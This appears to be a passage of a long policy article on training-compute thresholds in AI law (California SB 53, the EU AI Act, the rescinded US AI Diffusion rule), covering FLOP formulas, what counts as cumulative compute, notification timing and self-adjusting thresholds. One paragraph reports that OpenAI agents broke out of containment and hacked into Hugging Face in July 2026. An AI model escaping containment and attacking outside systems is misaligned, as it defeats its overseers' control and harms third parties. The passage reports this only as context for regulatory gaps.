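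"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public data, replied to backslashN that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. On this reading, the models below the threshold include the later versions of Opus 4 and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of Opus 4 at about 3 × 10^26 operations in a low-precision number format. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. A detailed outside estimate was therefore too high by a factor of three or more.

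Anthropic is probably still regulated under SB 53, because the law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, and a single large Fable run would be enough. But according to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, and the statute defines "frontier model" by compute. Anthropic could release a model that led every benchmark at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and owe no transparency report on it. Anthropic does publish long safety documents with its models, so the public has lost little so far, but it has no legal right to that information for models below the threshold.

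In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving that incident outside the rules. The threshold is unlikely to be the only reason. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident when it causes death or injury, so a break-in at a software company would normally not qualify, whatever the model's size. California's government seems to see a gap in the definition as well. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented a plan in November that would extend the disclosure rules to loss-of-control scenarios like this one.

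Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when California was debating SB 53. Since June 2026 it has asked for 10^25, for large developers only. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The company cannot check this, since other developers keep their compute secret, as Anthropic did until December.

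If Anthropic is right about its lead, a compute threshold misses the most efficient developer first. Two companies could release equally capable models at the same time, and only the one with less efficient training methods would have to report. Lowering the threshold fixes this only until training methods improve again. Kaplan also thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. This is a forecast, and if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's own strongest models don't yet support it.

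Earlier models had already made size an unreliable guide to capability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Anyone choosing models for scrutiny by pretraining compute alone that summer would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-4.5 was older and weaker.

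### How long a lower threshold lasts

Suppose a model first reaches some capability with 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. After t years, a developer needs only 10^26 / 6^t FLOP to reach the same capability. That equals 10^25 when 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.303 / 1.792 = 1.285 years, or about 15 months

We start with Grok-3 because it was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. The table shows when a developer could have matched it with 10^25 FLOP, assuming for simplicity that Grok-3 used exactly 10^26. Patel and Han measured the lowest rate in small training runs.

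| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Month, starting from February 2025 | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 43 months | September 2028 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 25 months | March 2027 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 15 months | May 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could have trained a model as capable as Grok-3 below the EU's threshold since May 2026, a month before Anthropic began asking for a 10^25 threshold. A legislature that now lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore regain coverage of models at the current frontier, but not of all the capabilities that the old threshold covered when Grok-3 came out. In about 15 months, developers could match the capabilities of today's 10^26 models using less than 10^25. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, that would take two years.

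The weakening link between compute and capability matters mostly for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. For these, Erben and colleagues advise against using compute at all, because efficiency gains make it increasingly hard to match a given level of ability to an amount of compute. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem in the preamble of *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

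### Is compute a poor proxy or a good first filter?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that a fixed compute threshold will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cleaner data, training on a stronger model's outputs and techniques applied after pretraining had all allowed small models to outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. The executive order's threshold was also above every model then in use, so its drafters had to guess what would become dangerous at a scale nobody had observed.

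Two months earlier, Heim and Koessler had published their case for compute as a first filter. They already accepted much of Hooker's argument, asking regulators to update the threshold and add other metrics as the technology changes. California's expert group reached a similar view in 2025. It called compute an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, and wanted this screening followed by initial risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects in use.

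Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker on the link between compute and capability, since one would expect some frontier models to fall below 10^26 if that link shifts from year to year and from one company to another. The disclosure has less bearing on the link between capability and risk, because a frontier model under the threshold may be quite safe. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, as developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. With the same methods, a run with ten times the compute should still produce a better model. Compute is therefore a good guide to the relative capability of models from one developer at one time, but a poor guide across companies or years, which is the comparison laws need.

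Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as a first filter, for which missing an important model is worse than including a harmless one. Later evaluations will clear the harmless models with some extra time and paperwork, but nothing later in the process will find a model the filter missed. Forecasts of hundreds of covered models are therefore only a nuisance for their approach, but it fails if a single frontier model falls below the threshold. Anthropic's evidence indicates that a threshold of 10^26 has already failed in this way.

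A fixed threshold could still work at 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, so at least some of those under 10^26 must lie above 10^25, and lowering the number is the kind of update that Heim and Koessler asked for. By Kumar and Manning's medians, however, it would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028. Limiting the threshold to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would exclude many of these models, but it would also exclude a small company that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability. California's November plan, according to the Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under rules like that, the level of the threshold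 would matter much less.

Proposals for international agreements cannot rely on a second stage as easily. Many of them depend on governments monitoring large computing clusters, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model elsewhere. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, that assumption fails sooner. Another commenter in the same discussion, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than in Plan A's model and that a pause could not last as long.

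Nesov is less alarmed, because the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then have cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and Fable 5.2 would take more. By Clark's arithmetic, 10,000 H100 chips would need about five months to do 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI alone had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, so inspectors would be looking for a cluster with one fiftieth as many.

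## How is training compute counted when training methods change?

Whether a Claude model falls below 10^26 FLOP depends partly on which computation Anthropic counts. Its totals include reinforcement learning, so they are higher than totals for pretraining alone. Developers calculate training compute with one of two formulas instead of measuring it directly, and regulators have to decide which parts of development to count.

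### Two formulas

One formula works from the hardware, as outside estimates of GPT-4's compute did:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, its training compute is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

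The other formula works from the model's design and needs no information about chips:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters are counted.

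Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 7% higher. The short formula leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as texts get longer. The omission is small here because Meta mostly used texts of about 8,000 tokens, with much longer ones for only about 5% of the training. For a model trained mainly on very long texts, a developer would need the detailed count.

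The hardware formula gives a plausible result for the same run. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which would perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 68 days at 40% utilisation. But utilisation in language-model training ranges from about 20% to 60%, and the run would take 136 days at 20% and 45 days at 60%. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation could misestimate the compute by up to a factor of three.

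Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation. It covers everything that ran on the chips, however unusual the training method, and a developer can supply the inputs without revealing the model's design or the size of its dataset. However, it can't separate techniques that ran at the same time on the same hardware, and it misses work done on someone else's chips, such as calls to another company's model. Among 23 models with enough public information for both formulas, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore want providers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean, the square root of their product.

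The European Commission lets a provider use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as it documents its assumptions. A model reported at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25. At 4.6× growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases by 30% in about two months, so the threshold's age reduces the rule's precision far more than this tolerance does.

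The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Halving the number of bits per value makes chips run about twice as fast, so the same chips running for the same time can count as twice the compute. Counting operations equally is reasonable in a rule about capabilities, since Erben and colleagues report that, at equal FLOP, models trained at high precision perform only marginally better.

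### What "cumulative" includes

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used in training. Under Recital 111, this covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission decided that methods change too quickly for a complete list, so its guidelines give a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly updates its parameters. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

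Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower test that would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute.

Unlike SB 53, the Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule still covers the parameter updates. The model's attempts at each task are harder to account for, and they can use far more compute than the updates that follow. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, some 500 times less, so counting only the updates would have missed nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because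 the positions it produced suited that model at that stage and would have been much less useful for training another. The Commission's general rule also suggests counting the attempts, since they clearly contribute to capabilities. But the Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

There is disagreement over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. The European Commission counts it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Generating the data can therefore take more compute than training on it. Suppose the model that writes the data is as large as the one that learns from it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six.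 A developer that keeps one sample in ten spends 20 operations per parameter on writing for every six on training, so including the writing more than quadruples the count.

Erben and colleagues recommended excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, as they would for any other dataset, though they acknowledged that Recital 111 mentions synthetic data. They also noted that a developer often can't know how much compute was used to make the data. One public dataset drew on 17 models, many of them closed. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. Taken literally, the exemption would let a developer exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing the data.

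### Distilled, merged and abandoned models

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger parent model. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent toward the student's total. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP parent would stay under the EU's threshold, unless the compute used to generate those outputs pushed the total over. This is a large gap because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to reproduce a frontier capability.

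The law firm DLA Piper advises that distilled versions must take into account the compute of the original, although the Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude it. A provider that distils its own model may still be covered by another route, because the Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and it mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary.

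When a developer merges the parameters of several models, or builds a new model from old parameters, the European Commission adds up the compute behind all of them. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each and combined into a mixture of experts would count as 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the combined model as 10^25 FLOP, the compute of its largest component, because it mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they saw no evidence that this would become common. The Commission's rule closes this loophole, but it discourages developers from reusing old models even when doing so adds little capability.

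The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons its developers learn, such as compute used for abandoned experiments. It also excludes evaluations and adversarial testing. Erben and colleagues agree about excluding experiments, which they compare to earlier research that every new model draws on. But a company can use a lot of compute on research that reduces what its final run needs, and only the final run is counted. If Kaplan is right that compute matters so much for experiments, a developer's total computing capacity may be a better guide to its prospects than the reported compute of any one model.

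### When is a modified model a new one?

If the original provider keeps training a model after release, the Commission considers it the same model and adds the new compute to its total. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B.

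A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. The lower figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally regards models as general-purpose. An earlier proposal, described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, would have applied the 3.3 × 10^24 figure to all systemic-risk models. The Commission chose a relative test because a larger model needs more compute to learn from the same additional data.

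The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the cases that meet the one-third test as exceptional. This limits the burden on small companies, but the test can miss large gains in capability. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on the stages after pretraining, or a quarter of the compute used for pretraining. If a different company had turned V3 into R1, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold while producing a model that was much better at reasoning. DLA Piper also reports seeing fine-tuning with modest datasets quickly change what a model could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but only if it knew about the change.

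A company that meets the test with a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for such models and must itself notify the Commission. Its general documentation only has to cover its own changes and the data it added.

### Amendments since July 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment. The changes do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, Article 51 still refers to cumulative computation and 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026, but the 10^23 criterion it summarises is from July 2025.

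Enforcement has changed more than the counting rules. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Until then, its AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to use its formal powers where those failed, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

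### Compute spent on answers

The rules so far cover compute used to make a model. Developers and users can also improve results by spending more compute each time the model answers. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, explore several approaches, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 20% of the time and a program can check its answers. Ten independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, without changing the developer's reported training compute.

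Erben and colleagues think a threshold for developers is not meant to cover this, because the companies and people who use a model apply these techniques. That argument is weaker for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the developer itself trains the model to reason at length before answering.

As chips get cheaper, users can also afford more attempts with an old model, so its practical abilities can grow after the regulator has filed the notification. The compute figure doesn't reflect this growth, and an evaluation that allows one attempt per task could miss it too. Testers would need to give the model as much compute per task as a determined user could afford.

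### When must a developer notify?

The duty to notify falls on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The European Commission treats even a model kept in-house as on the market if the company uses it for processes that are essential to a service it provides to others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

The Act's two-week notification period can start before training does. Developers plan large runs and allocate chips to them in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate total training compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider reached it. If the provider contests the systemic-risk label, its duties continue while the Commission decides.

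Erben and colleagues mapped what a developer typically knows at each stage of a large training run:

| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum compute available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and a better compute estimate |
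| Committing chips | Up to 2 weeks before | The final configuration |
| Starting training | Day 0 | Actual speed and utilisation |
| Finishing training | 2–6 months later | The final compute figure |

They recommended a first notification once the developer has committed its chips, which they say happens between a few days and four weeks before training. A fuller notification would follow when training ends, and another when the developer has finalised the model. The early notice would give the regulator time to prepare, but there would be no model to test yet. The Commission did not adopt fixed stages. Under its rule, a provider that finishes its estimate a week before the run could lawfully notify a week after training has started.

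The stages become harder to identify when a company trains its models continuously. Suppose a provider pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, correctly concludes that it need not notify, and later adds reinforcement learning that uses a quarter as much compute, the proportion DeepSeek used for R1. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the notification threshold. The provider must notify once it knows the total will cross the threshold, possibly months after release. The Commission therefore tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider should notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

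### Checking a declared figure

A regulator can compare the hardware estimate with the one based on parameters and tokens, and ask the provider for the inputs to each. It can also make its own estimate from the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so smaller understatements could pass. A provider could also falsify both sets of inputs so that the estimates agree.

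Cloud companies' billing and monitoring records provide more independent evidence. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. The records are less useful if the developer owns its data centres or splits a run between several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from the companies.

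The regulator could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this test would often flag companies that had reported accurately. Outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, so a regulator using the same reasoning might have suspected the company of under-reporting when it was more efficient than they had assumed. An unexpectedly high score can justify asking for records, but it can't show that the declared compute is false.

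None of these checks finds a training run that a developer never declares. To find such runs, Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting employees who report violations. The strongest proposal is for chips to log their activity for inspectors to examine, but the technology is not ready, and it would need governments and chipmakers around the world to cooperate.

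## Can a threshold be written so that it adjusts itself?

Even an accurate compute figure is of little use if regulators compare it with an outdated threshold. Lawmakers can ask officials to update the threshold or write a formula that does so automatically. Existing formulas tie it to the largest training run, a fixed rate of growth, the best openly released model, algorithmic efficiency or money. Each formula replaces the assumption that the right number stays constant with another assumption.

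### A share of the largest training run

The simplest formula covers any model trained with at least a set share, such as one tenth, of the compute of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning describe how a regulator might identify the largest model in existence every three months. The rule would then cover any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next quarter would be 5 × 10^25. If somebody trained a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP during that quarter, the threshold would rise to 8 × 10^25 for the following one.

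This formula needs no forecast of how fast compute will grow. It does assume that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models roughly as they do now, so that a similar number of models come close to the leader each year. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of new models that would fall under three versions of the rule:

| Minimum share of the largest run | New models a year, 2025–2028 (median) | 90% range |
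|---|---|---|
| About 1/3 | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| 1/10 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| About 1/32 | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The medians barely change over the four years, because the threshold grows along with the models. By contrast, their median forecasts for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply about 48 newly covered models in 2028 alone. A threshold of one tenth would also fit the JRC study, in which Erben and colleagues suggest concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

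The real count has varied more than these medians. Kumar and Manning ran their method on past years and compared the results with the actual number of models within a tenth of the largest run, which was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts were inside the 90% ranges, but the range for 2021 was 5 to 34, with a median of 9.

The number of models covered depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. The largest run took 46% of the training compute in Kumar and Manning's data in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. If one run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes a twentieth, as many as 20 can. Suppose the largest run jumps from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP while every other developer stays at or below 4 × 10^26. The threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, a tenth of the new largest run, and the rule covers new models from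 only one company, although its rivals' models are as capable as before.

Erben and colleagues raise three objections to thresholds of this kind. One is that developers can't plan. A training run takes two to six months, so a model could be above the threshold when training starts and below it when training ends if a rival finishes a larger run in the meantime. A rule could avoid this by applying the threshold in force on the day training began.

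The second objection is that leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company could announce a huge run to raise the threshold and exempt its own smaller models, or keep the run secret to hold the threshold down and leave more of its rivals' models covered. Even without such tactics, a regulator relying on public information would often misjudge the size of the largest run. If outsiders overestimated it threefold, the threshold would be three times too high, equivalent to about nine months of growth at 4.6× a year. Compulsory reporting would largely solve this problem. Providers must already give the European Commission their compute figures when they notify it of a model above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission could calculate the threshold from them, at least for models sold in the EU.

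Reporting wouldn't help with the objection that Erben and colleagues consider most serious, which is that the formula ignores algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year. If the threshold stays fixed at a tenth of the compute used in today's largest run, developers could match today's leading model without crossing it after 15 months. If the threshold also rises 4.6× a year, they could do so after only about eight months, because the gap between the threshold and the compute needed shrinks by a factor of 6 × 4.6 = 27.6 a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it would take 25 months with the fixed threshold and between ten and eleven with the rising one.

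A moving threshold therefore stops corresponding to any particular capability sooner than a fixed one does. It suits a regulator that wants to monitor the leading developers, but it is worse than a fixed threshold for a regulator worried about a specific dangerous capability.

### A scheduled increase

Lawmakers could instead write the growth rate into the rule. Erben and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold reviewed every six months must allow for a doubling between reviews. Lawmakers could schedule the threshold to double every six months. Starting at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach 2 × 10^26 after one year, 8 × 10^26 after two and 3.2 × 10^27 after three.

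With a fixed schedule, developers could look up the threshold years in advance, and nobody would need to know the size of the largest run. But the schedule is only as good as its assumption about how fast the largest runs will grow. In the table below, the threshold starts at one tenth of the largest run and doubles every six months. The table shows what share of the largest run the threshold would be later if the largest runs grew at half or twice the assumed speed.

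| Time since start | Compute doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months, as assumed | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/7 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
| 1 year | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/40 |
| 2 years | 2/5 | 1/10 | 1/160 |
| 3 years | 4/5 | 1/10 | 1/640 |

If compute grows at half the assumed speed, the threshold overtakes the largest run after 40 months and the rule covers no new models. If compute grows twice as fast as assumed, the threshold falls to about 1/32 of the largest run within ten months. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, the rule would then cover 20 to 24 new models a year, and the number would keep rising. After one six-month period, the error is at most a factor of two in either direction, but after three years it is a factor of 8 in the slow case and 64 in the fast one.

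A legislature could plausibly have made an error this large before. A threshold that started at a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's training compute and doubled every 3.4 months, the rate Amodei and Hernandez measured in 2018, would have been more than 500 times GPT-4's training compute when OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

Lawmakers who schedule increases in the threshold should choose a growth rate at the low end of the estimates, because a threshold that rises too slowly creates extra paperwork, while one that rises too quickly exempts important models. If the threshold tripled each year while the largest runs grew 4.6× a year, it would fall from 1/10 to about 1/36 of the largest run over three years. That would be a nuisance for small developers and the regulator, but it wouldn't exempt anyone at the frontier.

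Developers may also time their work around known dates. A company whose next model would slightly exceed the threshold in June could wait for the July increase. Erben and colleagues expect this behaviour under any predictable review cycle. They prefer that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges, so that developers can plan and regulators can still respond to a breakthrough.

Their reasoning also depends on compute growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. They thought this was true in 2025 but stressed that the measurements were very uncertain, and they warned that the threshold might have to fall if efficiency gains overtook compute growth. Ho and colleagues later estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year, against four- to fivefold growth in compute, which suggests that this may have happened.

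Lowering a threshold on a schedule creates a problem by bringing old models under the rule. A drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4, which by then would be far behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest that the rule might need to exclude models by development date, which would make it much more complicated. They would rather deal with the spread of older capabilities by other means and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

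### The best open model as a floor

The United States briefly adopted a formula that depended on open models. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training used more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

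The adjusting clause also exempted some closed models above 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security wouldn't require a licence for closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. It reasoned that someone who wanted a model for hostile purposes would have no reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, would determine which open model was the most powerful. Exporters could apply the exemption themselves, using the government's guidance, or ask the bureau for a decision.

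In effect, the compute threshold was the higher of 10^26 operations and the amount of compute needed to match the best open model. If the best open model needed 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that would become exempt, and the threshold would triple without any change to the regulation. If the best open model needed only 8 × 10^25, the threshold would stay at 10^26. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open model above 10^26, so the clause would have had no immediate effect.

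This approach assumes that controls become useless as fast as open models improve. It is more precise than a schedule because it responds to what people can download, but it also makes the threshold depend on whoever publishes the strongest open model, in any country. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, calls this a ratchet, because the exemption covers more closed models as open ones improve. The exemption would be unlikely to shrink, since nobody can recall published weights. A company could also get its own closed models exempted by releasing a strong open one.

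Another weakness of the wording was that the bureau's explanation compares how powerful the models are, while the legal note compares amounts of compute. The note exempts any model trained with fewer operations than "the number needed" to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The rule doesn't specify whose training methods determine that number. If an open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the 50-fold saving that Magic reported would put the number needed at 6 × 10^24, and the note would exempt no model above 10^26.

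Using the open developer's own methods creates the opposite problem. A closed developer with better methods could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a stronger model than the best open one, and the note would exempt that model because 2 × 10^26 is less than 3 × 10^26. The bureau itself believed that closed developers had secret methods that gave them more capability from the same compute. Comparing benchmark results directly would have avoided both problems, but the outcome would have depended entirely on the choice of benchmarks.

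Nobody had to comply with the clause, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in its blog post *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that a formal notice and a replacement were still to come. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, now lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

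The clause's logic is sound for export controls, but it doesn't transfer well to rules on testing and reporting. A thief may gain nothing by stealing a closed model that is no better than a freely available one, but that model can still fail in ways that matter to its millions of users. And if a freely available model can help someone make a weapon, a government has more reason to test it. US policy has nevertheless continued to favour open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which the White House finalised in August 2026, leaves them out, and that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework.

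### Effective compute as a legal measure

A threshold could also adjust directly for better training methods. A law might cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to December 2023. A run completed in December 2026 would then count as its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gains of those three years. The actual compute needed to reach the threshold would fall as methods improve, so in principle the threshold would keep covering the same level of capability.

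The result depends on which efficiency estimate the regulator believes. The table shows the result for a run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 under each of the three rates used earlier for matching Grok-3.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run | Actual compute that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
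| 6× | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The same model is below the threshold at the lowest rate and above it at the other two. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 31, so developers and regulators would have good reason to argue about which study to use. An average rate would also be unfair to companies, since some train far more efficiently than others at any given time.

Measuring each developer's own efficiency would be fairer but harder. Lennart Heim set out the difficulties in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). A regulator must first decide how to measure equal performance, with options such as loss on unseen text, scores on human exams and usefulness in real work. These measures can diverge as sharply as pretraining loss and time horizons did between 2023 and 2025, and the regulator would then find very different efficiency gains depending on which one it used.

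The regulator must also decide when during development to measure a model. Heim estimated that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. The model's measured effective compute could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten depending on whether the regulator tests it before or after those improvements. Erben and colleagues point out that running the comparison at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive. Few researchers had studied the question when Heim wrote, and the estimates still vary widely.

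A more basic problem is that a developer can estimate its compute before training but can't measure its efficiency until afterward. Measuring efficiency requires testing how capable the model is and working out how much compute an older method would have needed to match it. By then the regulator already knows the model's capability and could base the rule on that. A developer could instead predict its efficiency from small experiments, but an outsider would struggle to check the prediction without seeing the company's methods.

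Publishing the figure would reveal commercial secrets too. If a company disclosed that a run of 10^25 FLOP had an effective compute of 5 × 10^26, its rivals would learn of a 50-fold improvement. Heim worries that this could intensify the race between developers. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of that harm. Heim also fears that a figure combining compute with capability would look complete, and that officials would see less need for proper evaluations.

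Heim's final objection is to the goal itself. In his view, a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves. A formula based on effective compute would always lower it at that maximum pace, even if society had become better at coping with misuse.

He recommended ordinary compute for laws, with regular reviews, and thought effective compute suited companies' internal policies, where developers can use it to decide when to test again. He left open the possibility that researchers would agree on a standard measure based on a fixed basket of benchmarks, which he compared to GDP per capita. Epoch AI's ECI and the AI Diffusion rule's reference to an aggregate of benchmarks are both steps toward such a measure. But benchmark aggregates measure capability, so they would be more useful for replacing a compute threshold than for adjusting one.

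### Thresholds in money

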